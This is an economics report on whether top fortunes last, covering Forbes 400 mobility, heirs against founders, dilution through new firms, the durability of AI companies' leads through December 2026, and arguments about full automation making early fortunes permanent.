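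The Forbes 400 has been growing more stable for decades. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, ranked the 200 richest families each year from 1985 to 2020. The correlation between a family's rank in one year and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010. Fewer new families reached the top 50 or top 100. Over the same period, the 50 richest families' share of the wealth in the data rose from about 35 to almost 55 per cent. *The Great Gatsby Curve Among America's Über Rich* (2023) also reports that movement on the list declined as inequality rose.

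Fernholz and Hagler give two possible reasons for some of the increase in stability. The early lists were probably less reliable, so corrections could look like movement, and more members may have died in the early years.

Founders of internet companies joined the world's richest people during this period, and most have remained among them. In March 2026, five of the eight richest people owed their wealth mainly to companies founded since 1994: Elon Musk, Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg (ranking from Scripps News, *Forbes 2026 World's Billionaires List is here*, 2026).

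### Family background

The economists Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh studied the people on the Forbes 400 in selected years from 1982 to 2011. The share who were the first in their family to run their business rose from 40 to 69 per cent. The share whose business was in technology, or relied heavily on it, rose from 7.3 to 25.5 per cent. Kaplan and Rauh argue that technology lets talented, well-educated people apply their skills on a much larger scale, as Bezos did in retailing.

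Korom and colleagues used a similar classification for every year. They counted a fortune as inherited unless its owner had built it more or less from scratch, so Donald Trump, who expanded his father's property company, counts as an heir.

| People on the Forbes 400 | 1982 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited their fortune | 58% | 33% |
| Grew up in a wealthy family | 56% | 29% |
| Grew up with some family wealth | 20% | 44% |
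| Grew up with no family wealth | 21% | 20% |
| Average founding date of the business behind the fortune | 1916 | 1965 |

The heirs' places went almost entirely to people from comfortable families. People who grew up with no family wealth held about a fifth of the places at both dates. François Crouzet found a similar pattern among the founders of British industry, who mostly came from the middle ranks.

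Finance was a larger source of the new fortunes than computing. Between 1982 and 2012, the share of people on the list whose wealth came from computer technology rose from 3 to 12 per cent, while the share whose wealth came from finance rose from under 5 to almost 21 per cent. The shares for energy and property fell the most.

### Whether heirs last longer than founders

The share of founders on a rich list can rise even if heirs are less likely than founders to drop off it. Korom and colleagues estimated each person's risk of dropping off the list in a given year. An heir's risk was about 40 per cent lower than that of a founder with the same current wealth, in the same industry and with an equally old family business. The risk was also slightly lower for people with relatives on the list, except in very large families.

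But heirs usually own older fortunes, and older fortunes were more likely to drop off the list, which offsets some of this advantage. Heirs who stayed on the list also slipped about three more places a year than founders did. Founders were more likely than heirs both to move up the list and to drop off it.

Arnott and colleagues also found that heirs' relative wealth fell faster than founders'. They tracked people who had been among the 30 richest until they died or dropped off the list. Relative to the average Forbes 400 fortune, founders' wealth fell by 1.1 per cent a year, their children's generation's by 3.2 per cent and their grandchildren's by 6 per cent, which halved the third generation's relative wealth in about 11 years.

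Arnott and colleagues conclude that heirs rarely inherit a founder's talent. Korom and colleagues emphasize that families without that talent can still, for example, keep control of a company and hire good financial advisers. They did not measure the quality of the advice, so that part of their explanation is an inference.

Forbes may also undercount heirs. Its reporters can value a founder's shares in one company fairly easily, but an heir's wealth is often spread over many assets. Korom and colleagues cite a comparison in which the values on estate tax returns averaged about half of Forbes's estimates. Federal researchers also identified 26 people who died rich enough for the list but had never appeared on it. Missing heirs would make inheritance look less important than it is, but they would explain inheritance's decline since 1982 only if Forbes had become worse at finding them.

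### Leaving the list without becoming poor

The minimum wealth needed to join the Forbes 400 was $75 million in 1982, $1.5 billion in 2014 and $3.8 billion in 2025. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold rose eightfold between 1982 and 2014, so a person at the bottom of the first list whose wealth had only kept up with prices would have had about $187 million in 2014, too little to stay on it. Manoj Bhargava, who created the 5-Hour Energy drink, dropped off in 2013 with $800 million.

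Families can also drop off the list by dividing their money. A single heir with $10 billion would have ranked high on the 2014 list, but ten cousins sharing that sum equally would all have missed it. Thirteen Rockefellers were on the list in 1982, but only David was in 2014. The du Ponts had at least 25 places in 1982 and none by 1999.

A search by surname misses heirs who have a different surname. Arnott and colleagues write that none of the 120 descendants at a 1973 Vanderbilt family reunion was a millionaire. But Korom and colleagues mention the Burdens, a branch of the same family, whose private investment office was still increasing their fortune six generations after Cornelius Vanderbilt made it.

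*The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, subtitled *The Rich Get Poorer*, disputes Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inherited fortunes tend to grow faster than the economy. Taken literally, the subtitle is wrong about the families of 1982, who became richer as a group. Korom and colleagues calculate that the list's total wealth rose almost eightfold after inflation between 1983 and 2013. If the original families still held 39 per cent of it, their members on the list alone had about three times as much as the whole list had at the start. This figure is rough because the dates differ by a year and the first lists missed some fortunes. Even so, the families' share fell mostly because other fortunes grew faster.

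Arnott and colleagues are more convincing when they compare fortunes with the financial markets. They calculate that a portfolio of 60 per cent American shares and 40 per cent bonds would have grown 28-fold between 1982 and 2014 if its owner had paid no tax and spent nothing. The wealth of the 69 surviving families grew 13-fold, and the average for all the original families was six- or sevenfold. Sixfold growth would be about 5 percentage points a year slower than the portfolio's.

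The gap includes everything the families spent, gave away or paid in tax, so it is not a measure of bad investing. The estimate also depends on guesses about the families that left. Arnott and colleagues assumed either that a departing family had fallen just below the threshold, or that it had done as badly as the average family that lost ground that year. They then stopped counting that family.

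Gârleanu and Panageas (2025), in *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, found a much smaller gap. They compared the average wealth of the 200 richest people each year with the wealth of those still on the list a year later. By this measure, wealth grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the S&P 500 with dividends reinvested, a difference that spending could explain. But the method drops anyone who fell off the list, which leaves out the people who lost the most. The true gap for the very rich therefore probably lies between these estimates.

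Older fortunes seem to have declined faster. Arnott and colleagues estimate that the ten richest American families of 1918 lost 5.3 per cent of their wealth a year relative to GDP per head until they left the lists of top fortunes, which would halve their relative wealth every 13 years. They describe their assumptions as generous because they gave a family that missed the 1982 list a fortune just below the threshold. But that threshold is for one person, so a family with 20 heirs just below it would have had nearly 20 times as much.

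A steep relative fall is also normal for anyone who starts so rich. John D. Rockefeller's fortune in 1918 was nearly two million times American GDP per head, and his grandson David's in 2014 was 51,000 times, a fall of 97 per cent. At an intergenerational elasticity of 0.72, a family with two million times the average would be expected to have only about 1,800 times the average after two generations. The comparison overstates how well the Rockefellers kept their wealth, because David was the richest surviving heir and GDP per head differs from average wealth. Even so, the fall is not evidence that industrial or computer technology caused the family's decline.

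### Old fortunes growing and new ones arriving

The share of wealth held by the richest Americans has risen sharply since the 1980s. It could have risen because people who were already rich pulled further ahead, or because newcomers with larger fortunes replaced them. Gomez (2023), in *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, separates the change into three parts:

change in the top share = within + between + demography

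The within term is how much faster the wealth of people already at the top grew than the economy. The between term covers people who enter or leave the top group because their wealth overtook or fell behind other people's. The demography term covers entries and exits due to death and population growth.

Suppose a country's total wealth stays at 1,000 and its four richest people own 100. Ten years later, the same four people own 104, but one of them has only 5 and has been replaced in the top four by a newcomer with 30. The top four now own 129. Growth in the original four fortunes accounts for 4 of the increase of 29, and the newcomer's arrival accounts for the other 25.

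The between term can't be negative, because a person who overtakes someone is richer than the person they replace. High turnover therefore raises the top share, so inequality can rise even as the names at the top change quickly. Gomez found that the between term accounted for half of the recent rise in top wealth inequality on the Forbes 400. An earlier version of the article reports that fewer than 10 per cent of the households on the 1983 list were still there in 2017, and points out that to say the rich are getting richer is to assume that the same people stay at the top (Gomez).

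In a supplement to the article, Gomez shows that the within term fluctuates from year to year, like stock-market returns. The between term tends to stay high or low for several years, as it would if a technology created a wave of new fortunes.

Newcomers matter so much partly because they do not all start at the bottom. For each year from 1999 to 2013, Gârleanu and Panageas looked at self-made people who had joined the list during the previous five years. Only 20.5 per cent were in the lowest 50 places, while 22.6 per cent were already in the top 150. Investors who gain a few per cent a year would mostly enter near the bottom, but these people owned large stakes in companies whose value had risen sharply.

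Growth in existing fortunes may matter more among wealthy people below the Forbes 400. Blanchet (2023), in *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, studied the richest 1 per cent of Americans, a group thousands of times larger, and found that their share of wealth had risen since the 1980s mainly because of higher saving at the top.

### Displacement risk

When technology changes, an investor who owns shares in every listed company can offset a loss at Sears with a gain at Walmart, but owns no part of companies that don't exist yet. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) uses the term displacement risk for the danger that innovation will cut the profits of existing firms and make older workers' skills less valuable. Investors cannot insure against this risk by buying shares from the founders of future companies, because those founders are still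 at school or not yet born.

Heirs cannot undo the loss by buying shares in new companies once they are listed. Suppose the existing companies are worth $98 billion and new ones worth $2 billion, owned by their founders and early backers, join the stock market. An heir with 1 per cent of the existing companies has $980 million, or 0.98 per cent of the new total. If she sells some of her old shares to buy new ones, she still owns 0.98 per cent of the market.

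If this happens every year, her share after *n* years is

1% × 0.98ⁿ

After 30 years she holds about 0.55 per cent of the market. If she divides it equally among three children, each gets about 0.18 per cent, assuming the family has sold no shares to pay for its spending. But if the market's total value has grown by 5 per cent a year after inflation, her holding is worth 2.4 times its starting value, and each child receives nearly four-fifths of what she began with.

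The calculation assumes that she does not use her dividends to buy more shares. If she reinvested dividends worth 2 per cent of her holding each year, while other shareholders spent theirs, she would roughly offset the dilution. Each child would still inherit only a third of the holding. The calculation also assumes that founders keep creating valuable companies in which she has no stake, an assumption that might not hold under full automation.

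Two per cent is a reasonable figure for the past. In *Drifting apart*, Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015) found that the total dividends paid by American companies grew about 2 per cent a year faster than dividends per share on the S&P 500, largely because new companies kept joining the index. In *Earnings Growth*, Bernstein and Arnott (2003) found that share prices and dividends grew 2 per cent a year more slowly than the economy during the twentieth century.

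Neither figure measures the value of new companies directly, and the rate is not fixed. Established companies also dilute their shareholders when they issue shares, and do the opposite when they buy shares back. MSCI's *Every Share Counts* reports that American buybacks have exceeded new issues. A buyback increases the remaining shareholders' stake in an established company without giving them a stake in new companies that are still private.

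Shareholders receive some compensation for displacement risk. *Drifting apart* estimates that this compensation accounts for about a third of the extra return that American shares earned over safe assets between 1966 and 2012. An heir who holds shares therefore grows richer relative to people who keep their savings in the bank, even as she falls behind founders.

She could also buy something that both old and new companies need, such as property or commodities. In Gârleanu and Panageas's model, these are safe from displacement, much as land under London was for the aristocrats who owned it. But they earn less on average because they are safer.

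### Access to private companies and higher returns

Rich families can often protect themselves against dilution most directly by investing in new companies before they reach the stock market. *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality*, a 2026 paper, suggests that such early investment has become more important. It values listed companies' patents by how share prices react when the patents are granted, then uses those values to estimate what private companies' patents are worth. Net of research spending, innovation has added about 2 per cent a year to household wealth since 1975, and a growing share of that has come from private companies.

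Early investors still miss some of the gain. In Gârleanu and Panageas's model, founters must keep part of their company, and each private-equity fund can reach only some of the new firms. An investor may therefore own a dozen start-ups and none of the few that succeed. Returns were similarly uneven across American public pension funds, which over the 15 years to 2018 earned between 4.7 and 7.3 per cent a year on listed shares, but between zero and 13.5 per cent on private equity, property and other alternatives. A family with good contacts might do better than most pension funds, but access alone does not guarantee higher returns.

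Large fortunes may also earn higher returns because their owners gain more from spending time on them. Best and Dogra (2023), in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York study *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality*, give the example of someone who could raise their return by 5 percentage points by managing their money full time. That would bring in an extra $50 million a year on $1 billion but only $500 on $10,000, so someone with $10,000 would be better off with a job.

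In their model, every household divides its time between paid work and managing its capital, and its return is

*p*(*e*) × *R*

where *R* is what well-managed capital earns, *e* is the share of time spent on management, and *p* rises with *e* until it reaches 1. A good investment plan works for the second million as well as for the first, so a household that doubles both its wealth and its management time more than doubles its income from capital. Richer households earn more and keep saving. Others earn too little to make saving worthwhile, and gradually spend what they have. In the long run, a small minority owns all the capital and manages it full time, while everyone else lives on wages.

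In the model, cheap index funds and automated advice can widen the gap by reducing how much full-time management adds to returns. Suppose a job pays $100,000. If full-time management adds 5 percentage points to the return, it beats the job for anyone with more than $2 million. If it adds only half a point, that threshold rises to $20 million, so the minority who still find management worthwhile must be richer.

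The model shows how an early lead could sustain itself, but it leaves out death, luck and new companies, so nothing in it can displace the people who start out richest. Best and Dogra leave open how much the mechanism explains in practice. They cite Norwegian records in which richer households earned higher returns even on the same type of asset. In Swedish records, however, richer households earned higher returns largely because they took more risk, and riskier investments also ruin more fortunes.

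The heir in the earlier example would need her holding to grow about 2 per cent a year faster than the existing companies just to offset dilution. For each of her three children to end up with the 1 per cent she started with, it would have to grow nearly 6 per cent a year faster for 30 years, after tax and spending. Fortunes on the Forbes 400 show no sign of growing that fast. The wealth of the 200 richest Americans has on average grown more slowly than the S&P 500, though they may well earn higher returns than ordinary savers, who keep much of their money in houses and bank accounts.

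## How durable AI companies' leads have been, 2022 to December 2026

Several of the newest large fortunes depend on AI companies keeping leads that are only a few years old. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that gave AI a mass market, on 30 November 2022, and four years is too short to measure persistence. More than two-fifths of the largest companies that Faccio and McConnell followed from 2000 still held their places 18 years later, so staying on top of AI for four years is not unusual. Losing a lead within four years is less common and therefore more informative.

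An AI company can have an early lead in any of four layers: chips, the data centres that house them, the models trained there, and applications.

| Layer | Leaders in late 2022 | Leaders in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | The same three, with specialists such as CoreWeave expanding |
| Public models | OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI, with Google close behind |
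| Applications | Hardly a market yet | OpenAI with the general public, Anthropic strong in coding |

### Chips and data centres

Nvidia, which designs the processors that most AI developers use, has the clearest lead. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion, or 93 per cent of revenue, up from $3.8 billion in the same quarter of 2022. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8 per cent, which a company with close competitors could rarely achieve.

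Google and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, are also potential rivals because they design their own AI chips. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, reports that the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products, about 70 per cent more than a year earlier. Their own chips have therefore not yet reduced their purchases. Other data-centre customers, including specialist AI clouds and ordinary businesses, nearly tripled their spending to $47.5 billion, which makes Nvidia less dependent on the largest buyers.

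Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. They reserve parts and factory capacity that competitors also need, but would become a burden if demand fell. The company's forecast for the next quarter assumes no sales of data-centre processors in China, so local designers there can grow without facing their strongest competitor. Nvidia also expects its gross margin to slip to 71–72 per cent.

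Nvidia's third-quarter results were the first since its founder, Jensen Huang, stepped down as chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). His fortune depends on the value of his shares, which he can keep without running the company.

Data centres have also stayed largely with incumbents. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had the biggest cloud businesses in 2022 and could pay for new buildings from existing profits. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023. AI users' demand for computing still appeared to be growing much faster than supply. While that shortage lasts, newcomers such as CoreWeave can find customers without taking them from the leaders.

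### Which company had the strongest public model

Leads among models have been much shorter. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, GPT-4 led for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model led for about seven weeks.

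Rankings based on people's votes have changed even faster. According to Aigazine, a small news site, the average model that reaches first place on the LMArena leaderboard now stays there for about 35 days and leaves the top ten after about seven months.

These figures are for individual models, however, and a company that replaces its own best model still has the lead. The table shows which company was ahead, based on Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

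| Company ahead | Period | Main models | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June to September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | o1-preview, o1 | 28 weeks |
| Google | March to April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | o3, GPT-5 | 31 weeks |
| Google | November to December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 weeks |
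| OpenAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 26 weeks |

OpenAI's leads as a company therefore lasted about six or seven months, several times longer than the typical model's lead, and it regained first place each time it lost it. The only other company to match OpenAI in these two years was Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok 4 scored about the same as o3 in July 2025.

The dates are less certain than the table suggests, because many of the gaps were smaller than the margin of error. In one edition of its scores, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 points, enough to lead for two weeks in February and March 2026. A later edition, which the table uses, lowered the score to 155.1, too low to take the lead.

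The contest has been closer since June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 arrived with almost the same score as OpenAI's best model. Its successor, Fable 5.1, was ahead in September, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a tie at 169 points between Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. By November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken the top two places, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

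Testers disagree about whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is better. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index on 3 December. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a test of 206 professional tasks, while judging it poor at software engineering. The previous pair had differed in a similar way. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave GPT-6 Astra the higher score overall and Fable 5.1 the higher score for software. A company can therefore lose first place in the general rankings and still keep the customers who care most about one kind of work.

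### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so these models limit what the leaders can charge for older capabilities. To measure their lag, Raschka found the day when a publicly available closed model first matched each model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

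The lag has not clearly shrunk. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and the spring of 2026, slightly more than it had measured in October 2025.

In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) showed that a trend line through one set of scores predicted that open-source models would catch up with the frontier on that date. Dborin did not trust the forecast, because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the lag on Raschka's index was still about three months.

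Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

All these measures leave out unreleased models, so the true lead at any time may be longer or shorter than the public one, or may belong to a different company. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Google's three weeks in first place in the spring of 2025 fell between those dates, so OpenAI may have had the stronger model all along. In 2022 it was Google that had announced a large language model, PaLM, that the public could not use, so OpenAI's first lead was partly a lead in releasing products.

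### Applications and the older technology firms

Newcomers have done best in applications. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in 2026, according to The Economist's *Could AI’s leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had almost no revenue in 2022. By August 2026 its revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growth to coding and other tasks that AI agents carry out.

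Yet the older technology firms stand to gain from the newcomers' success. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each take part in AI in several ways, so a company that falls behind in one can still profit from another.

| Company | Builder of models | Investor | Supplier of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, close to the leaders | Owns part of Anthropic | Rents out computing, including its own AI chips |
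| Microsoft | Has relied mainly on OpenAI's models | Owned about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025 | Rents out computing |
| Amazon | Ergo, about six months behind | Owns part of Anthropic | Rents out computing, including its own AI chips |
| Meta | Muse Spark, about four months behind in April 2026 | Bought 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, in 2025 | Builds data centres mainly for its own services |

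Google is the only one of the four to have led with its own model. Microsoft and Amazon have gained mainly by financing newcomers and renting them computers. Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, so it benefits from its supplier's rise in a way that IBM could not when it relied on Microsoft's operating system.

Such stakes also reduce an incumbent's risk of being displaced, because it can own part of a new company years before the public can. Ordinary shareholders in Microsoft and Amazon have benefited indirectly. Hoffman (2026) noted in a January opinion article that seven technology companies made up more than a third of the value of the S&P 500: Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. All seven were already very large in 2022.

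### What could make leads last longer

The most common argument that leading AI companies will stay dominant is that training models is expensive. *The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026) argues that concentration is built into the way AI develops. Developers improve models mainly by using more computing power and data, so each advance requires more capital. A leader also learns from its users and can reuse its equipment for the next model. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) likewise finds economies of scale that could concentrate the market, though it describes competition among the leading developers as fierce.

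These arguments imply that few companies will be able to compete at the frontier, but not which of them will be first. That fits the record well, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held almost every lead since 2023.

Nearly matching a leading AI model evidently takes much less computing power than building the leading model did. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with less than half the computing power used for GPT-4 and perhaps a seventh of that used for GPT-5. V4-Pro came out in April 2026, about eight months after GPT-5, and scored almost as high. Using more computing power also didn't always produce a better model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about 18 times as much as GPT-4 but scored lower than o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. These estimates are rough and leave out the computing power used in failed experiments.

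A shortage of chips protects companies that reserved capacity early. A developer with a good model but too few chips must turn customers away or delay training its next model. Fortune (2026) compares the owners of cloud computing and AI systems with the steel and railway magnates, whose fortunes came from controlling choke points. It also cites a 2024 warning by Susan Ariel Aaronson that governments could build too much AI capacity and create a glut, as they had with steel. A glut would hurt the owners of data centres and help developers that rent them.

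AI that speeds up AI research could have a larger effect on companies' leads. Suppose models gain 2 points a month on some index and a follower is four months, or 8 points, behind. If AI makes research four times as fast, and the follower gets equally good AI four months after the leader, it will still be four months behind, but the gap will have grown to 32 points, which could matter a great deal to customers. The lag in months grows only if the leader has research tools that the follower cannot get, for example because the leader keeps its best model for its own staff. If the leader sells that model to everyone, the follower can use it to catch up.

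Public models can already do parts of this work. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart described a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its research and publishing. The best models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short in designing experiments and interpreting results. In a later test, Hong found that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also did not meet the standard expected of employees. These results are only a rough guide to how much AI speeds up research at AI companies, because the tasks came from a small research group and the companies may have stronger models in-house.

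Government control over releases could lengthen or shorten the leaders' leads. A ban on open-weight models would remove the leaders' cheapest competitors. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the American government considered such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A rule that delayed the release of the strongest models would give rivals time to match the leader's public models, though the leader would keep its advantage in unreleased ones. If officials chose which models each company could release, political connections might matter as much as they did for the large firms of the twentieth century.

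### What could make leads shorter

AI companies can follow a leader cheaply in part by copying it. In a method called distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it published a version of Meta's Llama model trained on answers from its own R1. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models too. Leaders can make distillation harder by restricting access to their models, but they still have to show customers the answers they sell.

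Employees also carry knowledge between companies. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and three years after they left, their company had a stronger public model than OpenAI did. The Economist notes that Meta is spending enormous sums on AI researchers to catch up. By April 2026 this spending had brought Meta's new model, Muse Spark, to about the level that OpenAI had reached in December 2025. Heavy spending can therefore bring a company close to the leaders quite quickly, though Meta has not yet taken the lead.

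Cheap open-weight models are a more immediate threat to profits. In September 2026, Mozilla reported that closed models held the top four places on one index and open models held the next four. The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60 per cent as much. Mozilla also estimated that open-weight models took about 4.4 months to match closed ones on long tasks. Either kind was good enough for work that would take a skilled person less than eight hours, so many customers had little reason to pay for the best.

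Customers seem willing to switch. Cloutier and colleagues point out that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for paid work in early 2025, whereas the open-weight models of summer 2026 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Fireworks, which runs models for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. That was twice the volume OpenAI had handled for outside developers at the end of March, but the figures are several months apart in a fast-growing market.

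Anthropic's revenue grew very large even though cheaper models were only a few months behind. Either a lead of a few months is valuable in itself, or customers find switching harder than you would expect from the prices. Consumers may also be slower to switch than software developers, who can often change models by editing a few lines of code.

### AI company heads and earlier tycoons

A company can be valuable without making the person who runs it especially rich or powerful. The Economist compared five heads of AI businesses with the tycoons of 11 earlier waves of American technology over the past 150 years, from railways to the internet. The five were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

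For each earlier technology, the magazine chose the five people most responsible for controlling and popularising it. It scored everyone on their company's revenue, employment and market value at its peak, their personal wealth, and its own judgement of how firmly they controlled the company. It adjusted the figures for the size of the economy or population at the time.

Henry Ford ranked first. His fortune peaked at well over 1 per cent of American GDP, and his company, which his family wholly owned from 1919, employed about 0.15 per cent of the population in 1925. John D. Rockefeller was richer, with a fortune of about 1.5 per cent of GDP, but employed far fewer people. Jeff Bezos ranked fourth, Musk eighth and Zuckerberg eleventh. Musk owed his position mainly to cars and rockets, and Zuckerberg mainly to social media.

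Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were all in the bottom half. Their organisations have relatively few workers, and none of the three controls his organisation as Henry Ford did. OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023, Amodei owns only a small stake in Anthropic, and Hassabis works for a company that other people run. Ten years after it began, Ford Motor was making about $1 billion a year in today's money, whereas OpenAI at the same age was still far from profitable.

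The Economist calls its figures a best estimate because records for the early tycoons are poor. The comparison is also uneven, since it measures the earlier tycoons at their peak and the heads of AI companies near the start of the technology. It leaves out Jensen Huang, although his company, Nvidia, has earned far more from AI than OpenAI has.

A high place in the ranking does not indicate lasting dominance. More than 40 per cent of the cars on American roads in 1917 were Ford Model Ts, but General Motors had overtaken Ford by the early 1930s. The Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Rockefeller's Standard Oil in 1911, but he kept his fortune because shareholders received shares in the companies that replaced it.

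### The closest earlier periods

Each layer of the AI industry resembles a different period. The rapid changes among models are most like those in the early disk drive industry. But unlike many established drive makers, which were slow to respond, OpenAI has repeatedly replaced its own best model within months. This makes sense for a leader if it would otherwise almost certainly lose its customers to a rival.

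Nvidia's position is closest to that of the electrical equipment makers around 1900, which sold what every other industry needed. General Electric and Siemens went on to prosper, but Westinghouse and AEG fell behind, so Nvidia's lead may not last. Nvidia was almost 30 years old when ChatGPT appeared, older than General Electric was in the 1890s.

Data centres look more like the large software systems that helped protect leading firms after 2000, because both have high fixed costs but became available to rent. Applications most resemble the internet businesses of the late 1990s, when new companies grew quickly in new markets and investors valued them highly long before they made much profit.

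The companies founded during the AI boom could become another special generation, particularly if they benefit from learning by doing, as manufacturers founded around 1900 seem to have done. OpenAI was founded in 2015, Anthropic in 2021, and xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2023. But the manufacturers' advantage became visible only in lists made decades apart, and most of the individual leaders had lost their places by the later lists.

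## Would full automation make early fortunes permanent?

In every earlier technological revolution, people built new fortunes by founding businesses such as cotton mills, car companies and search engines, and older fortunes became a smaller share of total wealth. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, argue that advanced AI could end this process. They consider full automation, in which machines can do all work and labour no longer limits production. They predict that almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs, particularly those who saved most and invested for the long run.

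The argument that early fortunes would become permanent assumes four things. First, capital becomes able to replace labour, so owners' share of income keeps rising as they accumulate more capital. Second, people stop making new fortunes from wages or by founding companies. Third, some owners keep saving more, or earning higher returns, than others. Fourth, no tax, war or seizure resets the distribution of wealth.

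These claims are about owners, not companies, so they could hold even if the leading firms changed every decade. They also apply only after full automation arrives, and Trammell and Patel don't say when that will be. The founders who lead in AI in December 2026 could still lose their fortunes before then. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from earlier technologies went to people who could use them, such as merchants who sent goods by rail, rather than to the developers.

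### Hammers and hands

Trammell and Patel begin their essay with Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because accumulating capital used to weaken its owners' position. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer adds less than the first two did. As hammers become plentiful, the income from each one falls and wages rise. If that income falls fast enough, the owners earn less in total even though they own more hammers.

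When extra machines are of little use without extra workers, capital and labour are gross complements, which means that accumulating capital lowers the capital share, the part of national income paid to owners of capital. If accumulating capital raises that share, they are gross substitutes. Robots that need no human workers could stay useful however many there were, in which case their owners' share of income would grow.

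Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how readily firms switch between capital and labour when their relative prices change. In the standard model, with technology unchanged,

capital income ÷ labour income = *c* × (*K* ÷ *L*)^((σ − 1) ÷ σ)

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent is negative if σ is below 1 and positive if σ is above 1. The table starts from a capital share of one-third.

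| Capital per worker | Capital share, σ = 0.5 | Capital share, σ = 1 | Capital share, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 times as much | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| 100 times as much | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |

Capital's actual share of income never collapsed as it does in the first column, because inventions kept making workers more productive, which has the same effect as adding workers. In rich countries the share has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent.

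Most evidence puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Among countries with the most advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, as you would expect if labour were scarce. If machines could already replace workers freely, machines could have built more machines without limit and growth should have accelerated, but in the leading economies it has been roughly steady for centuries.

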